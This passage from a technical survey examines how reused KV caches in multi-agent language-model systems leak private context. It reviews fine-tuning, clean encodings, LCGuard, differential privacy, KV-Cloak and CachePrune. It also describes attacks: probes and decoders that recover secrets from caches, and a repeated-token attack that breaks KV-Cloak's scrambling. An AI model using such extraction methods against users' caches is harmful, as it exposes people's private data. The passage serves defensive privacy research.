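Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the effect may be small when an agent can work out the answer alone. They gave receivers running on three sizes of Qwen3 either the sender's cache for the same question or one for a different question. In seven combinations of model and test, covering school mathematics, science and medicine, the matching cache raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Still, agents in a group could make the same mistakes more often without any change in their average accuracy.

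Agents that run on the same model tend to share its errors even when they hand off text. *The PIMMUR Principles* warns that copies of one model can reach a consensus that reflects its bias. An experiment would therefore have to give voters the same arguments in conditioned and in clean encodings, and compare how often they make the same mistake.

### When leakage is harmless or useful

Bai and Eisner write that leakage may be harmless, or even helpful, when agents are purely collaborating. A short message omits information, and its encoding may supply some of it without extra computation. In the MEMENTO experiments, for example, summaries were more useful when their encodings reflected the hidden reasoning.

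Brito and Baquero tested a case in which several specialist agents each held part of the evidence for a question, and a coordinator needed their information to answer it. With Qwen3-4B, the coordinator got 22 of 65 questions right when it received the specialists' full caches and 15 when it received text. The difference is small, but caches also did better in larger tests. They also took 21 questions that the coordinator had answered correctly from the caches and removed a specialist whose evidence was essential. Ten of the answers changed, so the coordinator had been using that specialist's cache.

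These caches included the entries for the evidence itself, so the coordinator received much more than traces in a message. It might have done just as well with the evidence pasted into its prompt, as Qwen3 models did in Cheng and colleagues' tests with made-up names and code words.

The benefit also depends on the system. In those tests, LatentMAS, which passes on the whole cache, scored nearly perfectly. With the released version of Cache-to-Cache, which translates one model's cache for another, the receiver was right about 23 percent of the time, whether it got the cache for the right question or the wrong one. A third system, which passes on 11 of the model's 36 layers, reached about 32 percent.

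Leakage can do harm even when agents share a goal. A hospital's scheduling and billing agents both work for the same patient, but a leak could give the scheduling agent a diagnosis it doesn't need. Agents that solve a mathematics problem together may have no private information to protect, but if one checks another's proof, a trace of the hidden reasoning behind that proof could lead the checking agent to accept a mistake in it.

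## Why fine-tuning gives no guarantee

Llama 3.1 8B had not been trained on reused encodings, so Bai and Eisner fine-tuned it to work with them. This repaired most of the damage from cache reuse, including the drop in Bob's cooperation. They still warn that fine-tuning "does not provide any strict guarantees" against leakage. Leakage is still possible despite the good results because the training corrects what the agents write, while a leak is a property of the stored vectors.

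### How the training works

The method is a form of *distillation*, in which one system learns to imitate the outputs of another. In this case the two systems are the same model in two versions of the workflow:

1. Run the workflow many times with text handoff and record every message the agents write.
2. Run it again with cache reuse, but force the agents to write the recorded messages. At each token, compute the probability that the model would have chosen the recorded token.
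3. Adjust the model to raise those probabilities.

If φ stands for the numbers that training can change, the loss is

L(φ) = −Σ log p_φ(recorded token | earlier tokens of the message, stored encodings of its parents)

where the sum covers every token that the agents wrote in the recorded runs. The gradient passes back through all the prefill and decode steps. An error in predicting Bob's reply can therefore change how the model encodes Alice's message as well as how Bob uses it.

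Bai and Eisner trained *low-rank adapters* and left the original parameters alone. An adapter changes a weight matrix W to

W + (α/r) B A

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. They set r to 64 and α to 32, and the adapters changed less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. A few hundred recorded runs were enough. Even the most expensive training on math problems took under three hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

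### What the training repaired

Two of the tests were about blockage and involved no secrets. In the first, the model had to answer two trivia questions in one message. The table shows how often it was right:

| How the model encoded the questions | First | Second | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, as with text handoff | 71.8% | 74.8% | 56.4% |
| Separately, with the second placed after the first | 2.0% | 61.0% | 0.4% |
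| Separately, with both in the same position | 32.8% | 26.2% | 0.4% |
| Separately, in the same position, after fine-tuning | 68.1% | 71.9% | 49.3% |

Two passes through 200 examples were enough to recover most of the original accuracy on new pairs.

The second test was to write a story that included 30 given concepts. One call divided the concepts into two groups, two parallel calls each wrote half of the story, and a final call merged the halves. With text handoff, the stories included 81.0 percent of the concepts. The share fell to 63.0 percent when the final call reused the encodings of the two halves in the same position, and fine-tuning on 100 runs raised it to 81.6 percent. The tuned workflow also covered both groups equally well, whereas text handoff covered the first group somewhat better.

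GPT-4o compared the stories in pairs. It preferred text handoff to untuned reuse in 56 percent of pairs and preferred reuse in only 6 percent. After fine-tuning, it preferred each in 30 percent of pairs. As a control, Bai and Eisner fine-tuned the text-handoff workflow on its own outputs. They conclude that fine-tuning has no general benefit. This holds for the number of concepts the stories included, but GPT-4o preferred the stories from the tuned text-handoff workflow in 68 percent of pairs, so some of the recovery in quality may be unrelated to reused encodings. The test used only 50 sets of concepts.

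The largest tests used competition problems from MATH:

| Model | Workflow | Text handoff | Cache reuse | Cache reuse, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Iterative debate | 39.0% | 24.8% | 38.6% |
| | Tree of Thoughts | 39.6% | 30.2% | 41.4% |
| | Parallel debate | 64.6% | 52.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Iterative debate | 76.5% | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| | Tree of Thoughts | 63.0% | 56.0% | 64.6% |
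| | Parallel debate | 42.2% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Iterative debate | 78.6% | 84.6% | Not tested |
| | Tree of Thoughts | 62.8% | 72.6% | Not tested |
| | Parallel debate | 45.8% | 56.4% | Not tested |

After fine-tuning, only Llama in parallel debate scored significantly below text handoff, with an interval for the difference of −9.0 to −0.02 points. In iterative debate, Bai and Eisner's table puts tuned Llama 0.4 points below text handoff, although their text says it scored higher. The intermediate messages mattered a lot. When Bai and Eisner trained Llama to produce a workflow's final output in a single call, it scored between 1.8 and 29.6 percent.

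Bai and Eisner suggest that fine-tuning might also help Qwen3-14B, which was significantly more accurate with cache reuse than with text handoff even without tuning. This is doubtful, because their method trains a model to imitate text handoff. If some of Qwen3-14B's gain came from reasoning leaked through the encodings, imitating text handoff perfectly would remove that part of the gain.

### Bob's behavior after fine-tuning

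For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bai and Eisner set aside 400 games for training and 100 for tuning decisions, then tested the model on 500 others. Bob's cooperation returned almost to its level under text handoff:

| Alice's orders | Text handoff | Cache reuse, fine-tuned | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 76.8% | −6.1 to +4.4 |
| Always cooperate | 87.7% | 83.9% | −6.0 to +2.8 |
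| Always defect | 72.8% | 68.3% | −8.1 to +3.7 |

Reusing the cache without fine-tuning widened the gap between Bob's responses to Alice's two sets of orders from 14.9 to 31.5 points, and fine-tuning narrowed it to 15.6. This is good evidence that the training removed much of the orders' extra influence on his decisions, rather than just making him friendlier to everyone.

This result doesn't show that the influence is zero. The remaining excess of 0.7 points has a 95 percent interval of about −7 to +8, if the games under different orders are independent. When Alice has orders to defect, the interval in the table includes both no remaining drop and a drop of 8.1 points, nearly a third of the original 26.1. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus one point would take about 17,000 games, and the result would still describe only Bob's average behavior in this one game.

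### The argument against a guarantee

The argument has four premises:

1. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the words in the recorded messages.
2. An encoding that holds a secret can lead to the same probabilities as one that doesn't.
3. Training and testing cover a sample of the secrets, conversations and questions that could occur.
4. A test that finds no significant effect may have missed a small one.

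If these premises are true, neither a low loss nor a good test result puts an upper limit on what Alice's encodings reveal. The intervals in the Prisoner's Dilemma support the last premise, and the others need more explanation.

### Matching the words without cleaning the encodings

Suppose the training worked perfectly. Bob's reply R would then depend on Alice's words T and his own context B, but not on her secret S, so I(S; R | T, B) would be zero. His reply can't reveal more about the secret than her encoding C does:

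I(S; R | T, B) ≤ I(S; C | T, B)

A zero on the left therefore puts no upper limit on the right.

In the two-layer game, training could make Bob's choice independent of Alice's orders by setting either the 0.2 in her encoding or his multiplier of 4 to zero. Both changes would give the same loss, but only the first would remove the orders from the encoding.

Imitating text handoff may even require the encodings to contain private information, because the loss also covers Alice's own messages. If she opened at $9,000 for some clients and $9,500 for others in the recorded runs, the tuned model has to do the same. Its state just before it writes the number must then reflect something about the client's price. The model computes keys and values from these states at every layer, so the cache will usually contain some of that information too. The state can also reflect how likely the model was to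 pick the other number, which the message doesn't show.

A model's states can reveal much more than its words. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for ten random even numbers. A linear probe on the model's state at the first token identified the PIN's first digit 97.8 percent of the time, for PINs that were not in the probe's training data. The best probes for the four digits averaged about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent by chance. The state held this information even though the model didn't need the PIN for the task. These probes read states rather than keys and values, and the model had not been specially trained to keep secrets.

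The lists of numbers also leaked information about the PINs. Bhardwaj and colleagues used the model's weights and the prompt template to compute how likely each list would be under different PINs. With about 20 lists per PIN, they recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, even after discarding every list that contained the PIN or a close variant. This kind of leakage occurs through the text itself, so it also affects text handoff, and a model trained to imitate text handoff would learn to reproduce it.

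Training that targets only outputs can leave private information recoverable from caches. *LCGuard* reports results for agents trained with the method from *PrivAct* (2026), which rewards a group of agents for protecting privacy in their final outputs. In one test with Qwen3-4B, this training cut the leak rate from 58.0 to 18.0 percent, but a decoder that read the agents' shared caches still recovered the private input in 84.5 percent of cases, down from 87.1. Across all the tests, the decoder's success rate fell by 2.5 to 16 percentage points. A large drop was unlikely because these caches included the entries for the private text itself, which the agents needed to read. The traces in a message might respond more to training.

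Researchers have found similar results in models trained to hide a fact. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), one model refused to admit it knew the user's gender, but its internal activity during the refusal clearly indicated "female". *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that models trained to avoid saying a certain word still carried recoverable information about it. In both cases, the training had also taught the model the secret, so the results are weaker evidence about a secret that appears only in a prompt.

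Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran a cleaner test of whether training a model to match another's outputs removes its underlying abilities. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs almost completely agreed. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so it had kept some of its hidden ability. A third model, which started from random parameters and was trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

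In Lee and colleagues' study, the abilities that survived training therefore depended on the model it started from. Bai and Eisner start from a model that already stores private context in its encodings and change less than 1 percent of its parameters. The comparison is only an analogy, because Lee and colleagues studied abilities stored in a model's parameters rather than text stored in a cache.

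### Questions that the training did not cover

Bai and Eisner also gave the tuned model the 100-game prediction test, which was not part of its training. Bob predicted cooperation in these shares of games:

| Alice's orders | Text handoff | Cache reuse, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 87% |
| Always cooperate | 96% | 84% |
| Always defect | 70% | 60% |

They conclude that fine-tuning restored Bob's decisions but not his predictions, presumably because they had trained only the ordinary workflow. The data support this conclusion mainly when Alice had orders to cooperate, where the shortfall in Bob's predictions was 12 points, with an interval of about 4 to 20 if each condition had 100 games. The 10-point shortfall when she had orders to defect could be due to chance, and there was no shortfall when she had no orders.

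This result supports the premise that training on one kind of output can leave another uncorrected. The tuned Bob predicted defection too often from an honest partner, but that error isn't evidence that he could still detect Alice's orders. He predicted cooperation 24 points more often when Alice had orders to cooperate than when she had orders to defect, close to the 26-point gap under text handoff.

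His decisions in these games followed a similar pattern. He defected 7 or 8 points more often than under text handoff in all three conditions, so asking for a prediction seems to have undone some of the repair. But his responses to the two sets of orders differed by 13 points, the same as under text handoff.

A developer can't train or test on every question that someone might later ask Bob. If a tuned model revealed no secrets in 500 independent tests, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true leak rate would still be about 0.6 percent, or 60 leaks in 10,000 negotiations. That limit applies only to negotiations like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a client who keeps trying new questions until one works.

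### Could training clean the encoding anyway?

Because the gradient reaches Alice's encoding, fine-tuning might remove her secret there, even though the loss doesn't require it. The two-layer game shows when this would happen. Let e be the strength of the signal in her encoding and m Bob's multiplier. Bob still attends to her token with a weight of 0.5, so his logit is +0.5em or −0.5em, and the loss is lowest when em is zero. If training adjusts e and m directly in very small steps, their squares change at the same rate, so the difference

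m² − e²

stays constant. The game starts with e = 0.2 and m = 4, so training ends with e = 0 and m just under 4. In this case it removes the leak completely.

Suppose another model starts with e = 4 and m = 0.2. Bob behaves exactly as before, both at the start and throughout training, but training ends with m = 0 and e just under 4, so anyone who reads the encoding can still tell what Alice's orders were. Which number shrinks depends on the internal scale of the signal, which can't be inferred from Bob's behavior. In a real model, training can reduce the loss in many more ways, and could easily use a mixture of them.

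Experiments confirm that adapters can change a cache in ways that affect behavior. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks and then swapped caches between each tuned model and its original. The original model usually adopted a trained habit, such as always answering in German, when it ran on the tuned model's cache. Swapping caches generally didn't transfer a trained skill, such as extracting records in a set format, because the skill depended mostly on the tuned parameters used during decoding. Learning to disregard another agent's orders could resemble either case.

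They also found that much of the change was concentrated at a few positions, often the markers between turns, which were the same in every training example. Similarly, training might teach Bob to ignore stray instructions but store that habit in the markers of his own prompt, leaving Alice's message unchanged.

A similar swap could settle the question for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A researcher would keep the words of Alice's messages fixed, vary her orders, and give the untuned Bob the tuned model's encodings of those messages. If his decisions still changed with her orders, the encodings would still carry the orders in a form he could use. If they didn't, the training would have changed the encodings enough to hide the orders from him, though perhaps not from a trained decoder. Nobody seems to have published this test.

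The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that training won't remove every trace, although it assumes updates to all parameters and so doesn't strictly cover adapters. The leak could still shrink until it no longer mattered in practice, but the developer couldn't tell from the training loss whether it had.

### Could training penalize the leak directly?

A developer could also train a decoder to recover the secret from the encoding and add a penalty to the loss whenever the decoder succeeds. LCGuard uses this approach, called *adversarial training*. It avoids the problem in the first premise because the loss now depends on what the encodings contain.

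However, a decoder measures the leak from below. If its average error is E bits when it sees both the words and the encoding, then

I(S; C | T) ≥ H(S | T) − E

Training with the penalty pushes the lower limit on the leak toward zero. This can happen because the secret is gone, or because the encoding now holds it in a form that this decoder can't read. In the car sale, Alice's opening offer leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about her client's lowest price. If the decoder extracts nothing from the encoding, its error is 1 bit and the lower limit is zero, but the encoding could still leak the full bit.

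Researchers have seen this failure in text models since at least 2018. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an encoder to hide a demographic attribute from a decoder, whose accuracy fell to 49.0 percent, no better than chance. A new decoder with the same design, trained on the finished encodings, reached 56.0 percent.

In *PASS*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap when they tested six protection methods on motion-sensor data. They scored how well decoders could infer a person's gender, using a percentage scale that rises with accuracy. Decoders trained alongside the protection scored between 0 and 18 percent, while new decoders scored between 56 and 66 percent. To train a new decoder, an attacker needed only a set of known examples to run through the finished protection. In *LCGuard*, a larger decoder also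 recovered more from the protected caches than a small one, succeeding in 36.5 percent of cases compared with 28.5 percent.

Low decoder scores would therefore establish that particular decoders fail on secrets like those in the test. That is useful evidence, and it improves as the decoders get stronger, but it isn't a bound. A bound requires a quantity that is provably at least as large as the leak, and training has to keep that quantity small. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes one for a representation Z of an input X with a sensitive attribute S. It is an upper limit on

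I(Z; S) + I(X; Z | S)

The first term is how much the representation reveals about the attribute. The second is how much it reveals about the rest of the input, which often includes the information that makes the representation useful. Reducing the total limits the leak, but it can also remove some of that useful information. In the car sale, this could include what Bob needs to understand Alice's offer.

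## Ways to prevent or limit leakage

Developers can guarantee against leakage by controlling which text the model attends to when it encodes a message. Training and testing can't provide that guarantee. One way to control this is text handoff, which gives each receiver only the words of the message. Another is a shared clean encoding, which the model computes without private text and all the receivers use. Other protections make private text harder to extract from a conditioned encoding, or keep the cache away from people who shouldn't have it.

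### Text handoff

If Bob encodes Alice's message himself, his encoding C_Bob depends only on her words T and his own context B, so

I(S; C_Bob | T, B) = 0

This is true for every model, every secret and every question Bob's client might ask, as long as the program has no other route from Alice's private text to Bob. It also makes text filters reliable, because Bob encodes only the filtered text.

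Text handoff does nothing about the words themselves, which often reveal more than they should, as the AgentLeak tests showed.

### A clean encoding for all receivers

When several agents read the same message, the system can encode it once, without private text, and give them all the resulting cache. This is as safe as text handoff if every receiver is allowed to see everything that went into the encoding, including text that entered through earlier messages.

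To state the rule exactly, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the texts whose encodings the model attended to while it encoded message m. The full set of sources is

A(m) = {m} ∪ A(p₁) ∪ A(p₂) ∪ …

If V(x) is the set of agents who may see text x, the agents who may safely reuse the encoding of m are those in

⋂ V(x), taken over every x in A(m)

The rule works because an encoding is a fixed function of its source texts, their positions and the model, so an agent that is allowed to see all the sources could have computed the encoding itself. However, keys that keep their original positions reveal how much private text came before the message. The program can avoid this by encoding the message at its position in the public conversation.

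*Flowsh* (2026), which presents a command shell for AI agents, uses the same intersection to control access to documents. If agents A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both.

If this were applied strictly to words, Alice couldn't send Bob any message, because she writes with her private prompt in view. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the general problem that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced a language model's output. A system therefore has to assume that the output carries the restrictions of every input, and the restrictions accumulate until they cover everything.

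A developer who wants Alice to negotiate must therefore allow her words to go to Bob, whatever influenced them. Their encoding is easier to control. The program encodes the released words again in a context it selects, and the attention mask determines exactly which sources contribute to the new encoding.

### How one conditioned ancestor breaks the rule

Suppose Carol joins the car sale as a mediator. All three agents may see the ground rules and the public messages, but only Alice may see her prompt and plan.

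| Encoding | Texts the model attended to | Private text among its sources | Who may reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's message, as she wrote it | Ground rules, her prompt, her plan | Her prompt and plan | Alice |
| Alice's message, encoded again | Ground rules | None | All three |
| Bob's reply, encoded again after the clean version of Alice's message | Ground rules, Alice's message | None | All three |
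| Bob's reply, encoded again after the original version of Alice's message | Ground rules, Alice's message | Alice's prompt and plan | Alice |

Both versions of Bob's reply have the same words, and in both the model attended only to public messages. They differ only in which stored copy of Alice's message the model used. A program that checked only the immediate parents would approve both, and Carol could pick up traces of Alice's orders from Bob's reply.

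Encoding Bob's reply again wouldn't help if the model still attended to the original copy of Alice's message. The program has to replace the earliest conditioned encoding and then re-encode everything that depended on it.

Prompt Choreography has the functions needed to re-encode a message without its private context. After `decode` returns Alice's message, the program can look up its text, pass that text to `prefill` with only public parents, and give the other agents the new identifier. Bai and Eisner re-encoded messages in a similar way to test the effects of leaking only Alice's prompt or only her plan. They leave the choice of safe parents to the developer.

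Ikeda and colleagues adopted clean encodings after their surname test. Their system now builds a document's cache without user-specific text or anything else that comes before the document.

### What a clean encoding costs

Suppose Alice writes a 500-token message for five receivers. The table shows how many tokens the model must encode after she finishes, and how many copies of the encoding the server then holds, including her own.

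| Method | Tokens encoded | Copies stored |
|---|---|---|
| Text handoff | 5 × 500 = 2,500 | 6 |
| One clean encoding for all receivers | 500 | 2 |
| Plain reuse of Alice's encoding | 0 | 1 |

The clean encoding avoids 80 percent of the work of text handoff. Based on Ye and colleagues' figure of 430 milliseconds for a 3,000-token prompt, encoding a 500-token message would take roughly 70 milliseconds on similar hardware. Plain reuse would save only those 70 milliseconds over a clean encoding, while writing a message of that length typically takes several seconds. The extra copy takes up 28 megabytes, at 56 kilobytes per token.

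With only one receiver, a clean encoding costs as much as text handoff and adds blockage, so text handoff is the better choice.

A clean encoding doesn't reflect any receiver's private instructions, so the blockage remains however many receivers there are. The developer can reduce it by letting the model attend to the earlier public conversation, if the encodings of that conversation are clean too. This should prevent the worst failures that Bai and Eisner saw, in which the model encoded two questions separately and answered only one. Fine-tuning may recover much of the remaining lost accuracy. Secrecy wouldn't depend on the fine-tuning, because the encodings would contain nothing private.

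Developers can get a similar result from ordinary prefix caching by putting the public conversation at the top of every agent's prompt and the private instructions after it. The agents then have the same prefix, so the server can share its encoding without causing leakage or blockage. But the model has to encode each agent's private text again whenever the conversation grows. In the example, this arrangement takes less work than text handoff only if each receiver's private text is shorter than 400 tokens. The agents may also respond differently to instructions that come last.

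### Recording where an encoding came from

To apply the sharing rule automatically, a program needs a record of each encoding's sources. It can't infer them from the message text, since Alice's conditioned and clean versions encode the same words.

*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) describes a related gap in three independently written add-ons that let vLLM servers share caches between machines. All three look up entries by the prompt's tokens alone, so two requests with the same tokens can share an entry even if their sharing policies differ. A server should reuse an entry only if the entry fits the requesting configuration and the request has permission to use it.

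AAFLOW+, a system described in *Stateful Operator Abstraction with Zero-Copy Distributed KV Cache Orchestration* (2026), attaches more information to each cache, including its owner and whether it came from a direct prefill, a transfer, a copy or a restricted combination of other caches. To enforce the sharing rule, the record would also need to list every source text or, more compactly, the agents allowed to see all the source texts.

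### LCGuard

LCGuard, released in May 2026, is for agents that pass each other caches instead of text. It alters each cache before the handoff to make private inputs harder to reconstruct.

The attacker in *LCGuard* can read some or all of the caches that agents exchange, for example through a compromised agent or the server's logs. The attacker knows the model family but not the private input s, and trains a decoder to reconstruct s from the observed caches M. The paper defines leakage by comparing two average errors:

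L_prior = E[−log p(s)]

L_rec = E[−log p(s | M)]

The first is the error of the best guess without a cache, and the second is the decoder's error with one. If the lowest price for Alice's client is equally likely to be any of four values, L_prior is 2 bits. A decoder that always gave the right price a probability of one half would have an error of 1 bit, so the estimated leak would be the remaining 1 bit.

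A small network alters the keys as follows, and a second one does the same for the values:

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ N(K))

N rescales each key, W₁ reduces it to a quarter of its length, σ is a simple nonlinear function and W₂ restores the length. The altering networks and the decoders train in turns:

1. Compute the agents' caches for a batch of examples and alter them.
2. Adjust each decoder to reduce L_rec.
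3. Adjust the altering networks to reduce L_task − β Σ L_rec.

L_task is the error on the agents' shared task, β sets the weight on privacy, and the sum covers all the agents. The minus sign rewards the networks when the decoders fail. These steps follow the algorithm in the paper's appendix. The formula in the main text is presumably a misprint. It has a plus sign and has the decoders maximize the total, which would train the networks to help the decoders and the decoders to fail.

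LCGuard has two versions. In one, each agent learns to protect its own handoffs. In the full-system version, all the agents train together against decoders with access to every cache. The table shows results for four Qwen3-4B agents working in sequence on PrivacyLens. Scores run from 0 to 1, and attack success is the share of private inputs whose meaning a decoder reconstructed correctly, as scored by a judge model.

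| Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LatentMAS) | 0.871 | 0.780 | 0.720 |
| PrivAct, which trains agents to protect privacy in their outputs | 0.845 | 0.612 | 0.700 |
| ADAPT, which adds random noise to the cache | 0.332 | 0.285 | 0.420 |
| LCGuard, each agent separately | 0.259 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| LCGuard, full system | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

Full-system LCGuard reduced attack success from 0.871 to 0.216, while helpfulness fell only from 0.780 to 0.710. It ran 3.6 times faster than agents that write text to one another, compared with 4.1 times for unprotected caches. ADAPT's noise also stopped many attacks, but it removed most of the caches' usefulness.

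Even so, the decoder still recovered more than a fifth of the private inputs. A higher β reduces that share, but helpfulness falls faster and faster:

| β | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.520 | 0.775 |
| 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.755 |
| 0.25 | 0.320 | 0.730 |
| 0.50 | 0.270 | 0.700 |
| 1.00 | 0.230 | 0.645 |
| 2.00 | 0.195 | 0.535 |

The paper attributes these scores to Qwen3-4B, but the first row is identical to its results for Qwen3-8B without protection. The row for 0.50 also doesn't match the main result, so the trend is more trustworthy than the individual numbers.

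The trend also casts doubt on the advantage of training all the agents together. By default, the full-system version used a β of 0.5 and the separate version used 0.25. In the table above, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers attack success by 0.05, slightly more than the 0.043 gap between the two versions.

Replacing a two-layer decoder that read only an average of the cache with a larger one, a four-layer transformer, raised attack success from 0.285 to 0.365 (with β at 0.25). Even the transformer was tiny compared with the model whose caches it read, so 0.365 is unlikely to be the maximum.

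The network adds a correction to the original key, but W₂ can only produce corrections in a quarter of the available dimensions, so the key passes through unchanged in the other three quarters. The paper applies the correction only to the final layer's keys and values. If the receiver also gets the lower layers, as in LatentMAS, those entries have no protection.

In the LCGuard tests, the attackers had the private input's own cache entries, which a developer could simply withhold. This limits what the results show about Alice and Bob, because the tests didn't measure how well LCGuard would remove the fainter traces in a message's own encoding.

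The Llama 8B table also lists the same attack success and helpfulness scores for PrivacyLens as for AgentLeak, to three decimal places, for all five methods. Scores from two different benchmarks wouldn't match that closely by chance, so the table can't count as evidence from both. The Qwen3-8B table has the same fault, but the Qwen3-4B and Gemma tables don't.

LCGuard comes with no formal guarantee, as the paper acknowledges.

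### Noise with a formal guarantee

Random noise can in principle limit what even a permitted receiver learns. Under *differential privacy*, any two secrets s and s′ must satisfy

P(noisy cache in E | s) ≤ e^ε P(noisy cache in E | s′) + δ

for every set E of possible caches. With an ε of 0.1 and a negligible δ, seeing the noisy cache could change Bob's odds between two prices by no more than about 11 percent.

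Luo and colleagues tested noise of this kind on whole caches and had to set ε to 100 million, because accuracy was near zero at 10 million. An ε that large gives no practical privacy guarantee. Even then, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.668 to 0.283 on MMLU and from 0.708 to 0.026 on a reading test. With calibration, their collision attack still reconstructed text from the noisy caches of a smaller Llama model with scores of 0.97 to 1.00. Noise strong enough to give Alice a meaningful guarantee would probably make the encoding useless to Bob.

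### Keeping the cache from the wrong people

KV-Cloak, CachePrune and Bio-MemArt protect caches from unauthorized people, but none of them limits what a permitted receiver can learn from an encoding.

**KV-Cloak hides stored caches.** Luo and colleagues designed it for servers that keep caches in memory or storage that an outsider or the service provider can read. It scrambles the keys in each block of tokens as

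K′ = U P (K + A) M

and treats the values in the same way. U and M are secret matrices, P puts the tokens in a new random order each time, and A is a secret mask that lets the server work out that order later. The server reverses the scrambling before the model uses the cache. It doesn't need to restore the tokens' original order, because the keys already encode their positions.

The scrambling left accuracy almost unchanged and took 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, or 0.45 percent of the time needed to compute the cache. But the scrambling is reversible, so Bob's model would still receive the same conditioned encoding, including any trace of Alice's plan.

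KV-Cloak's protection against outsiders has also failed. *When Shuffling Fails* describes an attacker who submits prompts that repeat a single token. All the rows in a block are then identical, so reordering them hides nothing. The attacker uses the resulting protected caches to learn how to undo the secret matrices, and can then read other users' blocks until the server changes its secrets. The attack worked on the official implementation, even though Luo and colleagues had foreseen the problem of repeated tokens and included the mask A to deal with it.

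Standard encryption is the safer choice. It took about 3 seconds per gigabyte in Luo and colleagues' tests, but those tests used an unoptimized implementation. Modern processors with built-in encryption instructions can encrypt several gigabytes per second.

**CachePrune also defends against the timing attacks described earlier.** In *CACHEPRUNE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep most of the sharing but exclude private text. After each request, a detector marks private tokens such as names and account numbers. From the text between these tokens, the system selects stretches whose tokens attend mostly to one another and stores their encodings. If another user's prompt contains the same stretch, the server recomputes the quarter of its tokens that depended most on text outside the stretch and reuses the stored encodings for the rest.

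In tests on three sets of documents, an attacker with unlimited probes recovered none of the marked tokens directly, but guessed 2.2 percent of them exactly and 6.4 percent in meaning from the surrounding text. The first token arrived up to 4.5 times faster than without sharing, and answer quality fell by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any private token the detector misses is still exposed. A detector that looks for personal details might not mark a client's lowest price, though a user could add a rule for it.

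CachePrune can also create the kind of leak that concerns Alice. The model may have encoded the reused stretches while attending to the private tokens before them. In the surname test by Ikeda and colleagues, a document's encoding carried a name in this way. Choosing self-contained stretches and recomputing some tokens probably weakens the traces of the private tokens. But the test with the simulated attacker couldn't detect these traces, because the attacker saw only whether a probe reused a cache. A real attacker could send a prompt containing the shared document and ask the model for the earlier user's name.

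CachePrune has a strict setting that marks everything a user writes as private. Even this setting wouldn't prevent leakage if a shared document came after the user's text. To prevent it, the server would have to encode the document without that text.

**Bio-MemArt checks who is asking.** A home assistant or office agent may store several people's past conversations as caches. *Bio-MemArt* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) attaches a numerical template of the owner's face or palmprint to each stored block. When someone asks a question, the system compares their face or palm with the templates and searches only the blocks whose templates match closely enough.

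With faces, the system accepted the owner 95.7 percent of the time and another enrolled person 0.9 percent of the time. With palmprints, the rates were 97.6 and 2.0 percent, though it accepted the wrong person 6 percent of the time on two of the ten palmprint sets. Each pool held the memories of at most five people. If the 0.9 percent error rate applied to each owner in a pool of 1,000, someone with no memories in the pool would unlock the memories of about nine people.

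Once the system accepts a person, it reuses the stored blocks unchanged. A similar check on agents could keep a stranger from reading Alice's message. But Bob is supposed to read the message, so he would pass the check and get her conditioned encoding of it. The system also can't tell from a single owner's template whether the model attended to someone else's text while encoding the block. It would need the full list of sources to determine that.

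### Guarantees, costs and remaining risks

KVEraser, partial recomputation and fine-tuning to match outputs may weaken the traces of private text in an encoding, but they don't set an upper limit on how much remains. The token counts in the table below are for a 500-token message with five receivers.

| Protection | What it guarantees | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text handoff | The receiver learns only what the words reveal | 2,500 tokens encoded | The words may reveal too much |
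| Shared clean encoding | The same, if every receiver may see every source | 500 tokens encoded, and some blockage | One overlooked conditioned ancestor |
| Differential privacy | A limit on what any reader learns, if ε is small | Caches became nearly useless even at a very large ε | At the tested noise level, attackers could still recover text |
| LCGuard | Nothing formal; the tested decoders failed more often | Several hours of training and a small loss of helpfulness | Stronger decoders, and entries that it doesn't alter |
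| KV-Cloak | Nothing against a permitted receiver, and its protection against outsiders has failed | Under 1 percent of the time to compute the cache | Attackers who can submit prompts and read the protected caches |
| CachePrune | Timing probes can't directly confirm tokens marked as private | A slight loss of answer quality | Private tokens that the detector misses, and traces in reused text |
| Bio-MemArt | Nothing formal; it usually turns away the wrong person | It refuses 2 to 4 percent of owners | False matches, and no limit on what an accepted user learns |
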